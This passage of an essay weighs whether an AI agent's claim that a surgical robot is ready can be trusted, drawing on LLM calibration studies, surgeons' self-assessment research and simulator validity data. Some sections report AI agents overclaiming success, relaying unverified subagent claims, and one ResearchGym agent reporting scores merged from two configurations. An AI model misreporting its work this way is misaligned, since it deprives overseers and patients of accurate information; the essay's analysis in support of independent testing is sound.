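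A report of "not ready" is much more informative than one of "ready". Agents would report "not ready" for only 15 of the 300 ready robots, compared with 140 of the 700 unready ones, so such a report lowers the probability that a robot is ready from 30% to about 10%.

Better questioning could make an agent's claim to be ready more useful. If a search for faults cut false claims from 80% of unready robots to 45%, and ready robots' agents still said "ready" 95% of the time, the claim would raise the probability that the robot is ready to about 48%. This is probably optimistic, because the search would also make some ready agents hesitate. For the claim alone to raise the probability to 90%, unready robots' agents could say "ready" no more than about 4.5% of the time. Asking the same agent ten times won't achieve this, because its answers are likely to share the same mistakes.

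### Why correcting the numbers isn't enough

An evaluator can correct for consistent overconfidence through recalibration. If an agent has been right 60% of the time when it reported 95% confidence, the evaluator can read "95%" as 60%. Yang and colleagues fitted a correction to each model's reports on some of the household tasks and tested it on the others. It lowered ECE for every model and every type of report, as the last column of the table shows.

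Their correction changes the confidence scores but not their order, so it can't make them better at separating failures from successes. In the most extreme case, it put all of Gemini's confidence scores for the last action in a single bin. ECE dropped to 0.03%, but the corrected scores were almost useless for deciding which reports to check.

A newly learned skill poses a bigger problem because the correction needs past outcomes from similar tasks. A long record of household chores might show that an agent usually succeeds about 70% of the time when it reports a 97% chance of success, but its success rate at the same reported figure could be quite different in bile duct surgery. Huang and colleagues had to refit their correction for each altered set of simulated tasks before testing it. For a new surgical skill, collecting enough outcomes would require the trials that the agent's claim was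 supposed to make unnecessary.

Some calibration carries over to new settings. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) reports that a separate confidence model, trained on mathematics, remained well calibrated on factual questions. It also kept an expected calibration error of about 9% to 12% when the researchers applied it to the same language model at other stages of training. *CALIBER* (2026) also found better calibration outside the subject used for training, but notes that calibration there "remains challenging". Both studies used written questions, however, and moving from mathematics to trivia is a much smaller change than moving from a simulator to a patient.

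Developers can also train an agent to report its confidence more accurately. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small language model in a text-based household game for stating confidence that matched the final outcome. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 42% to below 12%. Much of the improvement came from the model learning that it usually failed, as its average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%. The model also became better at predicting which tasks it would fail, but not at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

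This is still useful for checking a readiness claim, because the evaluator mainly wants to know whether the robot can do the task at all. However, the model had learned from 2,880 attempts in the same game, and a hospital can't provide thousands of operations with known failures for a robot to learn from.

Even after recalibration, the household forecasts had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 7% to 13%. Forecasts with that much error may be good enough for deciding which chores to give a robot, but they can't confirm the hypothetical claim that serious errors occur in no more than 1% of operations.

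### Honest mistakes and rewarded exaggeration

A false claim of readiness can be an honest error, as when a model mistakes an empty hand for a finished meal, or a habit that training has rewarded. If graders prefer reports of success and rarely check them, training will push a model towards reporting success, even if nobody asks for this. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents under no pressure or instruction to lie. It also quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". A language model that repeats a policy's score without checking it would do the same.

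The evaluator usually can't tell an honest error from a rewarded exaggeration by reading the claim, but a test whose cases, scoring and records the agent cannot influence works as a check for both. One *ResearchGym* agent shows why the records matter. It had to match images to text and text to images, and it reported scores of about 79% in both directions for a single method. The scores came from two different configurations, each of which scored 0.1% in the other direction.

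A surgical agent could similarly combine the results of one policy that clips ducts and another that clips arteries, and describe a single robot that does both. An evaluator who records the software version in every trial will find the mismatch whether the agent was confused or dishonest. The cause still matters to the developers, who may need to change how they reward reports, and to anyone relying on the agent's other statements.

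### Will better models solve this?

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models will be better at judging their own abilities. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested three families of models on 1,140 Python tasks. Newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting which tasks they could solve, although the Claude models improved. In a second experiment, the models chose whether to accept paid contracts, half of which they could complete. Even after failures, every model still expected to succeed on more than half. Some learned to turn down more contracts, which greatly improved their profits.

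Those models are now old. In *Blind Spots* (2026), the more capable GLM-5.2 overestimated its success on command-line tasks by 13 percentage points, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38, which supports the objection. But on a harder set of tasks the overestimates grew to 15 and 41 points, because the models lowered their forecasts by less than their performance fell. An agent moving to a more difficult physical skill could make the same error.

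The household tests also give some reason for optimism. GPT-6.1 Terra's reports of its progress so far had an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 4.6%, although the ECE of its forecasts before the task was three times as high. However, a model's position in its developer's range was a poor guide to how well it did the tasks or judged its own work. Terra did better than Sol at both, as did Claude Haiku compared with Claude Sonnet.

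Future agents may well become calibrated, probably sooner in programming, where developers can collect millions of outcomes, than in surgery. An evaluator would still need evidence that a particular agent was calibrated. To conclude with 95% confidence that at least 97% of an agent's readiness claims are true, the evaluator would need to see about 100 correct claims in a row, and checking each one would take a full test of a physical skill. If the agent were right 97% of the time, three in every 100 robots it declared ready would still not be ready.

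### Questioning the agent

The claim can still be a reason to start testing. In the Bayesian example, a robot has a 34% chance of being ready if its agent says "ready" and a 10% chance if its agent says "not ready". If testing time is scarce, it makes sense to test the robot whose agent says "ready".

Careful questioning can make the agent's report more informative. The evaluator should question the exact version that will be tested, before the trials begin and before anyone shows it a flattering summary of its results. The agent should list possible faults first and then give its confidence, since this order worked best in the programming tests. Saving the answers prevents the agent from revising them later and lets the evaluator score them against the results.

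A single overall estimate hides weak spots, so the evaluator should ask for separate estimates for each step and each kind of patient. Suppose the invented agent gives 97% for a routine case, 95% when bile obscures the camera and 82% when a clip slips. Slipped clips are a sensible place to start testing, because the household models ranked their tasks fairly well even though their numbers were inflated. The 82% may be inflated too, so the evaluator should not treat it as the actual recovery rate. The evaluator should also test a random selection of the cases the agent rates highly, because any fault it has missed will be among them.

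Other questions can check for the errors that Yang and colleagues found. For each simulated success, what in the final image shows that the clip is on the cystic duct? Was the clip still there at the end, or does the log only record that the jaws closed? Which situations has the policy never practised? If the agent can answer only from its list of actions, someone needs to inspect the recordings.

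*iAm.md* (2026) gives some support for using self-assessment to find problems. Its robot agent worked with a document that related each request to the robot's own configuration, and it turned earlier failures into checks that it reused when the request changed. The agent completed a task in 50 minutes with the document but did not finish within its 110-minute limit without it. The comparison was small. The self-assessment helped because it led to checks and corrections, and the researchers verified the result separately.

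An agent's doubts can also justify stopping, whether it says "not ready" before a trial or reports a problem during one. Once a robot is in use, the agent's confidence can also help decide when to hand over to a surgeon. Some stops will be false alarms. Kaddour and colleagues found that Claude's confidence fell during 97% of its programming attempts, by similar amounts whether it went on to succeed or fail. But before a robot has touched a patient, a false alarm only causes delay. If the agent later withdraws its objection, the evaluator should find out what changed and repeat any tests the change could affect.

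## How well surgeons judge their own skill

Surgeons often can't judge their own work well, even though they have years of practice and strong reasons to notice when they have hurt somebody.

A cochlear implant stimulates the hearing nerve through a thin strand of electrodes, which the surgeon slides into the cochlea, the fluid-filled spiral of the inner ear. Rough handling can destroy the patient's remaining natural hearing. In *Quantifying Soft‐Surgery in Cochlear Implantation*, Aebischer, Mantokoudis and colleagues (2026) had 30 specialists from 11 countries each insert electrodes into two model ears, using their usual gentle technique. The surgeons had a median of 20 years' experience with these implants.

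Sensors in the models recorded force and fluid pressure, and a microscope filmed the electrodes. The researchers combined six measurements, such as how much the force fluctuated and how far the electrodes shifted afterwards, into one gentleness score. After each insertion, the surgeon rated its gentleness from 1 to 10.

The surgeons' self-ratings were almost unrelated to their scores. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 with 0 meaning no relation, was −0.08 (p = 0.53, so chance alone would produce one at least this strong about half the time). The surgeons also couldn't tell which of their two insertions had gone better (correlation 0.07, p = 0.60), even when they rated one at least three points above the other.

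Sixty insertions are too few to rule out a weak correlation, and the score measures stress on a model rather than hearing loss. But there were real differences to notice, since the total size of the force peaks ranged from about 90 to 3,300 millinewtons, and surgeons who had done fewer than 50 insertions in their careers scored significantly worse than more experienced colleagues.

### Errors that nobody feels

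Aebischer and colleagues think the surgeons misjudged their work because they could not sense what was going wrong. The force peaks are often too small to feel, and the electrode movements that cause pressure waves can be as small as a few thousandths of a millimetre. The membranes inside the cochlea can also tear under forces that human hands cannot detect, according to *Design of a Tool Integrating Force Sensing With Automated Insertion*.

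Surgeons may then rely on something they can notice, such as speed. Guidelines recommend slow insertion, but the slowest quarter of insertions, which took more than 200 seconds, involved more stops and backward movements and exposed the cochlea to significantly more pressure. A surgeon who went very slowly could have felt careful while exposing the cochlea to more pressure.

The same problem affects any report that relies on the reporter's own senses, however honest the reporter is. Suppose a robot makes a serious error in 5% of operations, but its sensors detect only one in five of these errors. Its agent would truthfully report errors in 1% of operations, which is within the limit in the invented claim. If there are no false alarms:

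reported error rate = true error rate × share of errors detected

The agent can't use its own records to work out what share of its errors it detects, because the errors it missed aren't in them. More practice doesn't help, since 40,000 runs that miss the same kinds of error would give a precise but wrong estimate. Somebody has to look for the missed errors another way, such as by examining the tissue after a bench trial.

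Engineers can give a robot senses that surgeons lack. *First clinical implementation of insertion force measurement in cochlear implantation surgery* (Rau, Böttcher-Rebmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that measures force during operations, and gives results from five patients. A similar sensor on a gallbladder robot could record how hard the robot pulls on the liver, if the readings reach the program that writes the report. The sensor wouldn't detect a clip that starts leaking the next day.

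Surgeons also miss visible errors. *Laparoscopic bile duct injury* (Dekker and Hugh, 2008) reviewed 49 patients whose bile ducts were injured during gallbladder surgery. In 42 of them, the injury happened because the surgeon misidentified a duct. In 70% of cases, nobody recognised the injury during the operation. Once a surgeon has decided that a tube is the cystic duct, what they see next can seem to confirm it.

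### Broader evidence on doctors and surgeons

Cochlear implants are an extreme case because so much of the damage is invisible, but doctors misjudge more ordinary skills too. Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues (2006) reviewed 17 studies that compared doctors' ratings of themselves with an outside measure, in *Accuracy of physician self-assessment compared with observed measures of competence*. Of the 20 comparisons in these studies, 13 showed little or no relation, or an inverse one, and seven showed a positive relation. The reviewers considered the evidence "suboptimal in quality", and it covered many kinds of medical work besides surgery.

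Several of the studies found that the least skilled doctors and the most confident ones assessed themselves least accurately. Similarly, in the programming tests, Gemini solved the fewest tasks and gave the highest estimates of its success.

Part of this pattern may be arithmetic. If every surgeon rates themselves 4 out of 5, those whose colleagues also rate them 4 will seem to judge themselves accurately, and those whose colleagues rate them 2 will seem to overrate themselves badly, even though none of them has shown any self-knowledge.

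That objection partly applies to *Evaluating the Impact of Surgeon Self-Awareness by Comparing Self vs Peer Ratings* (Varban, Thumma and colleagues, 2020). The study covered 25 weight-loss surgeons who had each submitted a video of a typical stomach-reducing operation, which the surgeon and their peers rated from 1 to 5. The six surgeons who overrated themselves most had an average peer score of 2.98, compared with 3.79 for the six at the other end. The two groups had similar complication rates for the type of operation in the videos, but in gastric bypass, a more complex procedure, the overraters' leak rate was more than twice as high.

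The surgeons who overrated themselves may simply have been the weaker ones. Still, the averages imply that they rated themselves about 4.7, while the other group rated themselves about 3.6, so an evaluator relying on self-ratings would have preferred the surgeons with more leaks.

A later review of surgical skills alone, *Self-Assessment of Surgical Skills* (2020), is more encouraging. It covers 40 studies with 1,753 participants, who still tended to overrate themselves. They were more accurate if they were older or more experienced, or if they watched a video of their performance, and less accurate under stress. *A novel tool for assessing psychomotor proficiency in laparoscopic cholecystectomy* likewise found that in simulated gallbladder surgery, self-ratings agreed better with peers' ratings as experience increased, although agreement was limited overall.

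This seems to conflict with the results for the cochlear specialists, who had plenty of experience. Experience probably improves self-judgement only when surgeons find out how well they did. A surgeon can't learn to recognise harmful forces, even after twenty years of inserting electrodes, if nobody measures them.

### When self-ratings agree with experts

Some trainees judge themselves fairly well. In *Self-assessment in laparoscopic surgical skills training* (Ganni, Chmarra and colleagues, 2016), 35 surgical residents removed a gallbladder from a pig liver in a training box. Each resident and an expert then separately filled in the same form, which covered instrument use, tissue handling, errors and the end result of each step. The rank correlation between their total scores was 0.64.

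The residents judged their own skill much better than the cochlear specialists did. Agreement was weakest for tissue handling, where a patient might need it most, with a correlation of only 0.30. The residents also slightly overrated their end results. The experts gave instructions during the procedure when they thought it necessary, so some residents probably had a clue that things were going badly.

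A structured form helps by asking surgeons about particular events instead of a general impression, but it isn't enough to make their self-assessments reliable. In *Are Self-Assessment and Peer Assessment of Added Value in Training* (2020), 79 participants in paediatric surgery workshops used one to score themselves after practising a complex operation on a model. Their scores did not correlate significantly with the experts' scores (correlation 0.18, p = 0.12).

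Seeing the result also helps people judge their own work, if they know what to look for. In *Are Plastic Surgery Trainees Accurate Assessors of Their Own Microsurgical Skill?*, Carolan, Milling and colleagues (2023) asked 27 trainees to stitch together a chicken artery, then cut each artery open and photographed the inside at 25 times magnification. The trainees checked their own photographs against a list of ten common errors, and two experts did the same without knowing whose work they were scoring.

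The 20 novices found a median of 4.5 errors in their own work, while experts found a median of 7.25 in the same work. The novices missed errors even though they had the evidence on a screen with the list beside it. The seven more experienced trainees found a median of 4.0 errors in their own work, and the experts found 4.5. This gap was clearly smaller, but seven people are too few to show that experienced trainees judge themselves accurately.

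Teaching people the scoring standard can quickly improve how they judge themselves. In a later study of 60 residents, *"Reflection-Before-Practice" Improves Self-Assessment and End-Performance*, Ganni, Botden and colleagues (2018) gave half of them a 30-minute session on the scoring form, with examples of good and bad technique. The average gap between a resident's own score and the expert's was 1.5 points out of 48 in this group and 3.83 in the other, and 7 residents overrated themselves, compared with 14 in the other group. The researchers grouped residents by course date rather than at random, and the group with the extra session also operated better, so the session may not explain all of the difference.

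Practising without a standard for comparison can make surgeons' self-assessments less accurate. In *Are General Surgery Residents Accurate Assessors* (2017), residents who only practised an endoscopy task became less accurate about their own performance, while those who watched an expert became better at judging their speed and efficiency.

Regular contact with the people who set the standard may also help. *Entrustable Professional Activities in General Surgery* (2020) compared residents' self-ratings with senior doctors' ratings of them, using the units of work that now underlie the trainee supervision levels. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.57, and residents tended to rate themselves the same as the senior doctors did or slightly lower. Residents agreed more with senior surgeons (0.58) than with emergency doctors (0.36), perhaps because they had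 learned the surgeons' standards.

Some favourable results, though, rest on comparing group averages, which can match even when individual ratings are wrong, because people who overrate themselves cancel out people who underrate themselves. Ganni and colleagues concluded in 2016 that self-assessment is reliable partly because they found no significant difference between the average scores that residents and experts gave. In the untrained group of the 2018 study, the average difference for tissue handling was zero, but individual residents were off by an average of 1.27 points. Trainee vets' ratings in *Structured assessment of a cadaveric orthopedic surgical training program* also did not differ significantly from the experts' overall, but the kappa for their agreement was between 0 and 0.18. A match between group averages is therefore little use to an evaluator who has to judge one robot.

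### Confidence after a simulator course

Training can raise people's confidence whether or not it makes them safe to operate. In *Low confidence levels with the robotic platform among senior surgical residents*, Schlottmann, Long and colleagues (2019) asked 20 senior residents how confident they felt before and after simulation training in robotic surgery on blocks of pig tissue. After three days, average confidence had risen from 5.05 to 7.50 for suturing and from 4.91 to 7.41 for stapling. Tou, Au and colleagues (2024) give these figures in *European Society of Coloproctology guideline on training in robotic colorectal surgery (2024)* and point out that the study had none of the outcomes they class as critically important, which include deaths and complications.

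The scores record how the residents felt, and could be the same whether their stitching had improved a lot, a little or not at all. Confidence can rise because trainees have become familiar with a machine, or because they have spent three days on a course and want to believe it worked. A course could even take a trainee from poor to mediocre while making them feel ready for difficult cases, which would put patients at greater risk.

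To measure skill, an assessor would have to score each resident's stitching before and after the course, without knowing which attempt came first, and compare the change with that of residents who didn't take the course. Tou and colleagues describe a small trial that came closer to this, in which six residents who had virtual reality training did better on an exercise with a da Vinci robot than six who had none.

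Confidence can rise even more among beginners. *Simulation-Based Training Improves Ophthalmology Resident Confidence* reports that trainee eye doctors' confidence in one laser procedure rose from 2.82 to 8.21 after simulation training. But a good course doesn't always make trainees feel ready. In *RoboticSurgery4all*, every trainee rated an introductory robotic surgery course as good or excellent, but only 44% agreed they were ready to begin their robotic training.

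The developers of the hypothetical surgical agent might similarly cite its rise in confidence from 60% to 97% over 40,000 runs. That rise would be weak evidence of skill unless the agent's measured error rate on cases it had not practised also fell.

### Which causes apply to an agent

Undetected errors and misidentified ducts can mislead an agent as easily as a surgeon. Ignorance of the standard is more complicated, because a language model has probably read more surgical textbooks than any resident and can describe a well-placed clip. It may still fail to recognise one in an image, just as the novices in Carolan and colleagues' study read a list of faults and then failed to recognise them. An evaluator can test this with little effort by showing the agent recordings of well-placed and badly placed clips and comparing its scores with experts' scores.

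Experience is less likely to help an agent judge its own skill than it is to help a surgeon. Surgeons see some of their patients return with complications and can remember what they did. The language model that reports on a robot may learn nothing when the policy that controls it practices, unless engineers also train the model on the outcomes.

On the other hand, a robot can keep a complete recording, so its agent doesn't have to rely on memory. Watching video improved surgeons' self-assessment and might do the same for an agent. The programming agents, however, were overconfident even when they could see the finished code.

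Stress and embarrassment probably don't affect a robot's self-assessment as they do a surgeon's, although the robot's training may have rewarded exaggeration. Its self-assessment could still get worse in an emergency, for example if blood covers the camera.

The obvious remedy is to have someone else judge surgeons' skill, as hospitals do. In *Reliability test of a smartphone-based measurement tool*, senior surgeons rated trainees' operations more reliably than the trainees did, even though both groups had learned how to rate. But a colleague watching the cochlear specialists through the microscope could not have felt the force peaks either, so the evaluator needs instruments as well as an expert to detect errors of that kind.

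## How well simulator scores predict performance in the operating room

If neither surgeons nor agents can reliably grade themselves, an evaluator needs a test, and a simulator is usually the cheapest one. A trainee in robotic surgery typically sits at a console and does short exercises on a screen, such as stitching a virtual sponge. Software combines time, distance moved, instrument collisions and similar measures into a score. Box trainers are simpler. The trainee uses real keyhole instruments to move pegs, cut patterns and tie knots inside a box.

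Researchers often confuse whether practising on a simulator makes people better at surgery with whether a simulator score predicts who will operate well. Someone granting permission to operate needs to know the second. If 20 hours of practice improved every trainee by the same amount, the training would be a success, even if the scores were useless for telling the trainees apart.

### The benefits of practice

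Simulator training seems to help. Meling and Meling (2020), in *The impact of surgical simulation on patient outcomes*, reviewed 19 randomised trials of how simulator practice affects work with real patients. In the seven trials with usable ratings, practice raised technique scores by 0.54 standard deviations, or 0.42 without one outlying trial. A gain of 0.54 would lift an average trainee above about 70% of those who had not practised.

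Many studies don't test trainees on patients, though. George, Poomalai and colleagues (2025) found nine studies of virtual reality training for keyhole knee surgery, and only one tested the trainees on living people (*Can Virtual Reality Simulation Trainers Provide Transferable Skills in Knee Arthroscopy?*).

Practice can also improve speed more than technique, so an evaluator who measures only time could mistake a trainee for an expert. *Determining the metrics of competence in robotic hysterectomy* (Arcamo, Murugappan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2014 study by Culligan and colleagues in which 14 gynaecologists who were new to robots trained to benchmarks set by experts. They each spent about 20 hours on the simulator and also practised on pigs. In their first robotic hysterectomy, they took an average of 21.7 minutes on the timed part of the operation. Experts took 20.2 minutes, and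 four surgeons who already did the operation but had never used the simulator took 30.9. On the GOALS scale of surgical skill, however, the newly trained surgeons averaged 34.7 and the experts 50. The surgeons without simulator training averaged 31.1, which was not significantly worse than the trained group.

### Studies that found strong prediction

The most encouraging summary for robotic surgery is a 2021 meta-analysis of virtual reality simulators, which found a pooled correlation of 0.67 between simulator performance and experts' ratings of technique in the operating room. But the reviewers started with more than 14,000 articles and could pool only three studies, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.22 to 0.88, and the true correlation could be weak or very strong.

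An earlier meta-analysis gives a more precise estimate, but it covers all kinds of medical work rather than surgery alone. It included 33 studies of simulation tests, with 1,203 participants, most of them doctors in training. The pooled correlation between simulation scores and performance on patients was 0.51 (interval 0.38 to 0.62).

*From the simulation lab to the operating room* (Abreu, Farah and colleagues, 2024) is probably the best single study of this question in robotic surgery. It followed 27 general surgery residents who used a robot to join the stomach to the bowel, first in a simulated drill and then during operations to remove part of the pancreas. Two blinded graders scored videos of both using OSATS, a rating scale for surgical technique. The drill and operating room scores had a correlation of 0.74, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.87. Residents who made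 at least one error in the drill were also slower and got lower scores in the operating room.

Residents' technique on the drill predicted their later technique score better than their speed did. The correlation was 0.74 for technique and −0.52 for drill time, with faster residents tending to score higher. The difference in strength could be chance in a group this small, but it fits with the hysterectomy study and is a reason to have experts watch simulated work instead of relying on the software's numbers. The drill was also unusually close to the real task, since residents made the same join both times, while a test of moving pegs requires much less skill.

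Aghazadeh, Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Performance of robotic simulated skills tasks is positively associated with clinical robotic*, reported even higher correlations. They tested 21 urologists on four physical exercises and eight virtual ones, and experts rated the same people on one step of a robotic prostate removal. The rank correlation with those ratings was 0.83 for the physical exercises and 0.81 for the virtual ones.

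*Training in robotic-assisted surgery* (Rahimi, Uluç and colleagues, 2024) reports that 37 of 45 studies on whether simulation skills transfer to the operating room linked better simulation performance to better operating. The review describes control groups that had no simulation training, so at least some of these studies tested the benefits of practice, which is a separate question from whether scores predict performance. The count also ignores the strength of each link and the size of each study, so a weak correlation in 10 people adds as much to it as a strong one in 100. An evaluator therefore can't use the count to decide how much to trust a particular score.

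### Studies that found little or none

In a study by Steigerwald and colleagues, 14 first-year residents with almost no experience of keyhole surgery did four box-trainer tasks and then removed a gallbladder from a live pig. A surgeon who did not know their box-trainer scores rated how well they operated. The box-trainer scores explained none of the variation in those ratings (R² = 0.000, p = 0.98). R², the share of variation explained, is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.67 corresponds to an R² of 0.45.

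The same residents also did five tasks on a virtual reality simulator. R² was 0.48 for moving pegs, 0.49 for driving a needle and 0.05 for placing clips, the task closest to the invented agent's claim. None of the results was statistically significant. The researchers fitted up to four measures per task to 14 people, and four measures of pure noise would produce an average R² of about 0.31 in a group that size. These tasks, too, came after the pig operation, so the scores could not have predicted performance in it.

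A 2017 study of experienced surgeons had a similar result. Ten attending surgeons at the University of Virginia did four simulator tasks, and three experts then rated videos of their real operations. The correlation between the simulator scores and the experts' ratings was −0.03.

Arcamo and colleagues describe a 2021 study of hysterectomy by Berges and colleagues, in which 21 trainees' simulator scores had a weak negative correlation with their ratings in the operating room. The more senior trainees had a lower median simulator score than the juniors (78.8 compared with 86.8), but they operated about as well overall and used their two hands together better.

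The results in urology are mixed. *Effectiveness of Simulation-Based Training in Urology* (Bhardwaj, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) reviews 15 studies. In one, the simulator scores of 11 trainees predicted how well they rejoined the bladder to the urethra after a prostate removal. In another, the scores of 12 residents did not correlate significantly with how well they removed kidneys from pigs.

Simulator scores may predict performance in the operating room for only some movements. In *A Multi-institution Study on the Association of Virtual Reality Skills with Continence*, Chu, Wong and colleagues divided suturing into small skills and scored each one in virtual reality and in live surgery. Among surgeons with intermediate or expert experience, they report a positive correlation between the two settings for the angle at which the surgeon held the needle. A single overall score could hide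 this correlation by averaging the needle-angle score with the scores for other skills.

A score can also go out of date. In *Balancing the scales*, Johnson, Hays and colleagues (2026) tested 39 residents at the start of a two-week robotic course, after its virtual reality training, and again after further practice that included stitching artificial tissue. About half of the residents who began in the top or bottom quarter were still there after the virtual reality stage. By the end, neither earlier test predicted the final ranking, and half of the top performers had started in the bottom quarter. All three tests were simulations, so the results don't show how the residents would perform on patients, but they are a reason not to rely on an early score after a lot more training.

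### Range restriction

Part of the disagreement comes from who took the tests. If medical students and veteran surgeons take the same test, almost any sensible exercise will put the veterans on top, and they will also operate better. Among 20 surgeons with similar experience, the real differences are small, and a difficult patient or a bad morning can easily change the order. The test is the same, but its correlation with operating skill falls. This effect is called range restriction, and statisticians can estimate its size:

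r′ = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

Here r is the correlation in a wide group of people, u is the spread of simulator scores in a narrower group divided by the spread in the wide group, and r′ is the expected correlation in the narrower group. The formula assumes that operating skill rises in a straight line with simulator score and varies equally around that line at every score.

Suppose simulator scores have a correlation of 0.67 with operating-room performance across a wide group, and the scores of a hospital's candidates spread only 40% as widely. Among those candidates, the correlation falls to (0.4 × 0.67) / √(1 − 0.449 + 0.072), or about 0.34, and the share of variation in performance that the score explains drops from 45% to about 12%.

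Range restriction may explain why the Virginia surgeons' scores predicted nothing, since all ten already performed robotic operations. The hysterectomy trainees had to repeat exercises until they passed, which would also have narrowed the range of their scores. Successful training can narrow it too. In Johnson and colleagues' course, the standard deviation of the technique scores fell from 3.3 points to 2.2. A drop that large would reduce a correlation of 0.67 to about 0.52.

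Steigerwald and colleagues suggest that their novices were too alike for the test to separate, but that isn't a complete explanation. The box-trainer scores had an average of 195 and a standard deviation of 61, so the residents did differ in what the box trainer measures. The residents in Abreu and colleagues' study were also at a broadly similar stage of their careers, yet the correlation was 0.74. A test that closely resembles the operation may still predict performance among similar trainees.

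### Other reasons to distrust a correlation

Mixing novices with experts has the opposite effect and can make a poor test look good. Aghazadeh and colleagues tested 21 urologists, of whom 17 were trainees with a median of zero robotic operations and four were experts with a median of 117. If the four experts took the top four places on both the simulator and the real operation, and the trainees' order was completely random, the rank correlation would still average about 0.46. The reported figures are well above that, so the exercises probably separated some of the trainees. But the trainees ranged from 0 to 55 previous operations, so an evaluator could have got much of the same ranking by asking how many operations each person had done.

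*Quality over quantity*, a study of robotic simulator training in Brazil, cites correlations between simulator scores and previous operating experience as support for a simulator's predictive validity. Such correlations are reasonable evidence that a simulator measures something relevant to surgery, but showing that its scores predict performance requires comparing them with how surgeons do in later operations.

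Small samples make both the good and the bad results unreliable. With 14 novices, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.53 and 0.53. For the ten Virginia surgeons, the interval is about −0.65 to 0.61. These two studies make it hard to argue that a strong correlation holds for everyone, but neither comes close to proving that simulator scores are worthless.

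Ratings from the operating room can overstate a trainee's skill, because the supervisor may take over when the trainee struggles with a patient. This hides the worst performances and tends to weaken the correlation with simulator scores. Steigerwald and colleagues chose pigs partly because no surgeon would need to step in.

Raters who know the candidate can also distort the result. A surgeon who remembers that a trainee is senior, or scored very well on the simulator, may judge a clumsy stitch leniently. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that many of the urology studies used subjective ratings without blinding. In the hysterectomy study, the attending surgeon gave the rating immediately after the operation. Abreu and colleagues avoided most of this bias by using blinded video grading, which is one reason to give their result more weight than a sample of 27 residents would otherwise justify.

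### From a correlation to a decision

A correlation between simulator and operating scores that sounds strong can still leave a hospital with a lot of doubt about an individual candidate. Suppose both sets of scores follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution, and a candidate scores one standard deviation above average in the simulator, which is higher than about 84% of candidates.

At a correlation of 0.67, the best forecast for this candidate's operating score is 0.67 standard deviations above average. Individual results will spread around that forecast with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.67²) = 0.74. The average is therefore 0.67 / 0.74 = 0.90 of these smaller units below the forecast, and about 18% of a normal distribution lies further down than that. In general:

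P(below average in the operating room) = Φ(−z × r / √(1 − r²))

where z is the simulator score in standard deviations above average, and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. The table applies this to the pooled correlation, to both ends of its confidence interval, and to the lower figure for a group with a narrow range. The second and third columns give the chance of being below average in the operating room.

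| Correlation | Candidate exactly one standard deviation above average | Everyone who scores above average | Simulator score needed to cut the chance to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 41% | 43% | 10.3 standard deviations above average |
| 0.34 | 36% | 39% | 6.4 |
| 0.67 | 18% | 27% | 2.6 |
| 0.88 | 3% | 16% | 1.3 |

The 2021 meta-analysis is compatible with every value in the table, from 0.22 to 0.88. A good simulator score would be strong evidence about a candidate at 0.88, but little better than chance at 0.22.

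Raising the pass mark screens out more weak candidates, but it also rejects more good ones. At a correlation of 0.67, if the hospital passed only candidates who scored at least one standard deviation above average, about 10% of those who passed would still be below average in the operating room. The hospital would also turn away about 71% of the candidates who operate better than average. To reduce an individual's risk of being below average to 1%, it would have to require a score that only about one candidate in 200 achieves.

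"Below average" is also a strange standard for safety, since the below-average members of a group of excellent surgeons should still be allowed to operate. Correlation only shows how candidates compare with each other, and even the best of a group of beginners may be dangerous. Suppose three candidates score 70, 80 and 90 on the simulator and make serious errors in 9%, 6% and 3% of operations. Score and safety are perfectly correlated, but the best candidate's error rate is still three times the 1% limit in the invented claim.

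A hospital can deal with this by linking scores to a fixed standard, for example by recording how often people with each simulator score go on to make serious errors. If such errors occur in only 1% of operations, this would take hundreds of operations at each score level, far more than any of these studies included.

### From good technique to healthy patients

Most prediction studies stop at an expert's rating of technique. What matters to the patient is whether a better rating means fewer injuries.

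Birkmeyer and colleagues (2013) provided the best-known evidence that a surgeon's skill in the operating room predicts patient outcomes. Surgeons rated videos of their colleagues performing gastric bypass, a weight-loss operation, and those with higher ratings had fewer complications. *Evolution of the digital operating room*, a review of surgical video, also reports a link between skill and deaths. It describes a later study of 17 surgeons that attributed more than 25% of the variation in complication rates to differences in skill. A letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2014), objected that technique in gastric bypass is fairly standard, so Birkmeyer's finding may not hold for other operations.

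Later work on weight-loss surgery partly supports the objection. In *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery*, Varban, Greenberg and colleagues (2016) compared 20 surgeons' skill ratings for gastric bypass with their patients' outcomes after sleeve gastrectomy, a simpler operation that removes part of the stomach. Complication rates were 5.7% for the top quarter of surgeons and 5.5% for the bottom quarter. Although both operations are on the stomach and the same surgeons did them, skill at bypass did not predict complication rates after sleeve gastrectomy. An AI agent's good record on one procedure is even less likely to predict how it will do on another.

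In *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy*, Varban, Thumma and colleagues (2019) had surgeons rate videos of the operation. Across 25 surgeons, ratings had no significant correlation with overall complications (p = 0.30). However, only 0.24% of patients treated by the top-rated quarter of surgeons needed another operation, compared with 0.92% for the bottom quarter, and they also had less bleeding. The top group did about three times as many of these operations a year and more often reinforced the line of staples, which may have helped their patients as much as greater manual skill did.

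Skill may matter most soon after surgery. The University of Michigan's *Study examines surgical skill and weight loss surgery success* describes research on 3,631 gastric bypass patients that found no effect of the surgeon's rated skill on weight loss or wellness a year later. This is only slightly reassuring for a gallbladder robot, since a cut bile duct can harm a patient for years.

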